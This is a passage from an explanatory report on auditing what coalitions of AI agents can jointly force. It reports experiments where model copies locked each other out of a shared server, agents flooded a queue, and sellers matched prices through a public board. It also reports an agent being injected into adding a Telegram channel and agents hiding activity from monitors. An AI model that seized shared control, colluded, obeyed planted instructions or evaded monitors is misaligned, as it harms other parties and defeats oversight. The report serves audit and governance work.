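Under MPAC, an agent that leaves declares whether its unfinished plans should lapse, end at once or pass to another agent. If an agent stops responding, the coordinator suspends its plans, and another agent may take them over with approval.

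Rules like these can change coalitional power. Suppose the purchasing system let R1 take over R2's reviews whenever R2 went offline. B and R1 could then pay x together under Rule 2, although they cannot according to the list drawn up with R2 present. The auditor therefore needs a list for each set of agents that could be in the system, and needs to know who can make an agent leave.

Permissions can also change while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. An auditor who read the access records after the change would have understated how much the agent could spend. The framework recommends a fresh check before every important action, and time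 limits for helper agents, which might otherwise keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

### Conflicts over shared resources

Anthropic set up a direct conflict between three copies of a model, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. It told each copy to rewrite the same server program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The copies had enough control over the server to close each other's accounts. Anthropic owned all three, so they are only stand-ins for agents owned by different parties.

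Listing the agents' powers before and after a lockout would have shown an auditor that one agent could take control of the whole server. At the start, any agent could install its preferred language if the others did nothing, but none could force that result, because the others could undo its work. Once an agent had locked the others out, it could decide the language alone. But the auditor would have had to know that all three agents were there. Each owner's records, read separately, would have shown one agent with administrator rights, which looks normal.

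Nobody could have predicted from the list how often agents would use this power. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. The agents had the same access in every trial. Removing their control over each other's accounts would have prevented the lockouts with any of the models.

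In another experiment by Anthropic, agents managed jobs in a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. If such a system could process 300 requests a second, any ten agents each sending 30 a second could fill it, with or without an agreement. An auditor would find this power only by including "the queue is full" among the outcomes, which is easy to forget because no agent is trying to achieve it. Limiting each agent to five requests a second would raise the number of agents needed from 10 to 60.

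Qian and colleagues tested a milder conflict over shared code. Alice's agent planned to fix a security flaw in two files, and Bob's agent planned to reorganise those files and a third. Both agents could edit everything, so a list of their powers would have shown that either could overwrite the other's work in any file. Their declared plans narrowed the problem to two files. The agents agreed that the security fix should go first. When Bob's agent then submitted changes based on the old version, the coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid its work. This safeguard would have failed if the coordinator had not known which agents were involved, because it cannot compare the plans of an agent that edits the files without joining the session.

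Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, let anyone change an existing post without logging in, so a post could become harmful after somebody had checked it. An auditor who tested the software would have found that any single agent could rewrite what all the others read, but one who relied on a description of the intended permissions would probably have missed this.

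In other cases, complete information about powers would not have been enough. Hammond and colleagues trained one simulated driving agent to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The two agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for agents without this training. Together, the two cars always had the power to clear the road, but they followed different conventions.

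Older pricing software shows the same limit in a real market. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The stations could already have kept prices high together without the software. A list of powers would have identified them as a group to watch, but their entry would have been the same before and after margins rose.

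In several other reported cases, the central problem is that agents hide their activity from a monitor. A list of powers helps in these cases mainly by showing what the hidden activity could achieve.

### One owner behind many agents

Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. If those people controlled all the agents, each had about 88 on average.

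Hidden ownership can defeat a rule that counts agents. The limit of five requests a second does little to restrain someone who runs 60 agents. If one company secretly controls B and both reviewers, it can pay x by itself even under Rule 2. The list of what each agent can force is still correct, but an auditor who assumes three independent owners will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The proposed remedy is to link every agent to a verified person or organisation, with at most one basic credential per person. Everyone would need an identity check using official documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are hard to scale. Hammond and colleagues warn that closer monitoring of agents can also intrude on their owners' privacy. Checks on individuals might not reveal that one parent company owns two participants, so a shared purchasing system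 would also need its members to declare who controls them.

Operators can look for groups of agents that behave alike, as online shops do to find fake reviewers. This method requires no documents from honest users, but it may raise false alarms, because unrelated agents that run on the same model also behave alike.

### Tools and channels outside the inventory

An auditor's inventory of powers can become outdated within an hour. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent add a connection to the messaging service Telegram, which was not part of the original set-up. The agent then accepted messages from an outsider through Telegram. This added a participant and a channel, so the earlier inventory no longer described the system.

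Agents can coordinate through a channel that carries no messages. When Anthropic removed all direct communication between competing sellers, the sellers still matched each other's prices through a public listings board. The auditor should therefore record every place where one agent can see another's decisions, since seeing a decision first can give an agent powers it would otherwise lack.

Reid and colleagues recommend software that lets an agent connect only to approved tools and addresses, and tests in which people try to get around the restriction. This keeps the inventory more accurate because an agent cannot easily add to the tools it uses. But the agent can do fewer jobs, and someone has to review every new tool. Public directories are also changing quickly. The framework cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship on servers that offer tools to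 agents rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

A register of plans, like the one in MPAC, need not slow agents down. In one test by Qian and colleagues, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. However, this was a single run, and the agents in the slower version had to take turns. The register covers only what agents declare, and the protocol assumes that the coordinator is honest.

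### Organisations that keep permissions private

If R2's owner will not reveal whether R2 can cancel a payment after R1 has approved it, the auditor cannot tell whether B and R1 can force a payment under Rule 1, but can report both possibilities. More generally, an auditor who wants the upper limit of a coalition's power can assume that its members have every permission in doubt and that outsiders have none of them. The auditor will then not miss a power that depends on those permissions, but may make a harmless group look dangerous and lead the operator to add unnecessary approvals.

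Reid and colleagues do not expect organisations to open their agents to full inspection. They suggest joint tests in a shared trial environment, and cryptographic proofs of particular facts, which could show, for example, that a buyer has enough money without revealing the balance. Tests can show that a group has a power, but the group may also have powers it does not use during a test. The tests also require organisations to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial sensitivity to be a barrier, and suggest that governments help to arrange such tests.

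*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), a proposal to reform AI audits in general, offers another remedy. It suggests that regulators accept a confidential annex with a public summary where trade secrets or security prevent full publication. In a shared deployment, each organisation could show its permissions to the auditor alone, and the auditor would publish only the resulting list of powers. The participants would have to pay for an auditor they all trust and protect the annex, since an attacker could use it to choose which agents to compromise.

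### Guidance on joint powers

Ragnedda and Ruiu also summarise some existing audit rules. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act provides for assessments of high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed the relevant requirements. In its risk framework, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations to document a system's purpose and decide whether AI is appropriate for it. As Ragnedda and Ruiu describe them, none of these provisions addresses what agents of different parties could do together. Their article argues for reform and does not survey the law, so it does not establish whether another rule does.

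In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues recommended that tests for dangerous capabilities take other agents into account. They cite an experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each model alone did so in less than 3%. They did not recommend listing the outcomes that each coalition of agents can force.

The Australian framework of 10 August 2026 comes closest to describing a coalition-level assessment. For agents that deal with unknown parties, Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation make sure its own agents cannot cause serious harm through "the set of actions available to them collectively". The framework offers this as one possible control, not a legal requirement.

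Checking all of an organisation's agents together also covers every smaller group of them, but the wording does not cover coalitions that include another organisation's agents. Under Rule 1, the owners of B, R1 and R2 could each apply this control and find nothing wrong, even though B and R1 could pay x together.
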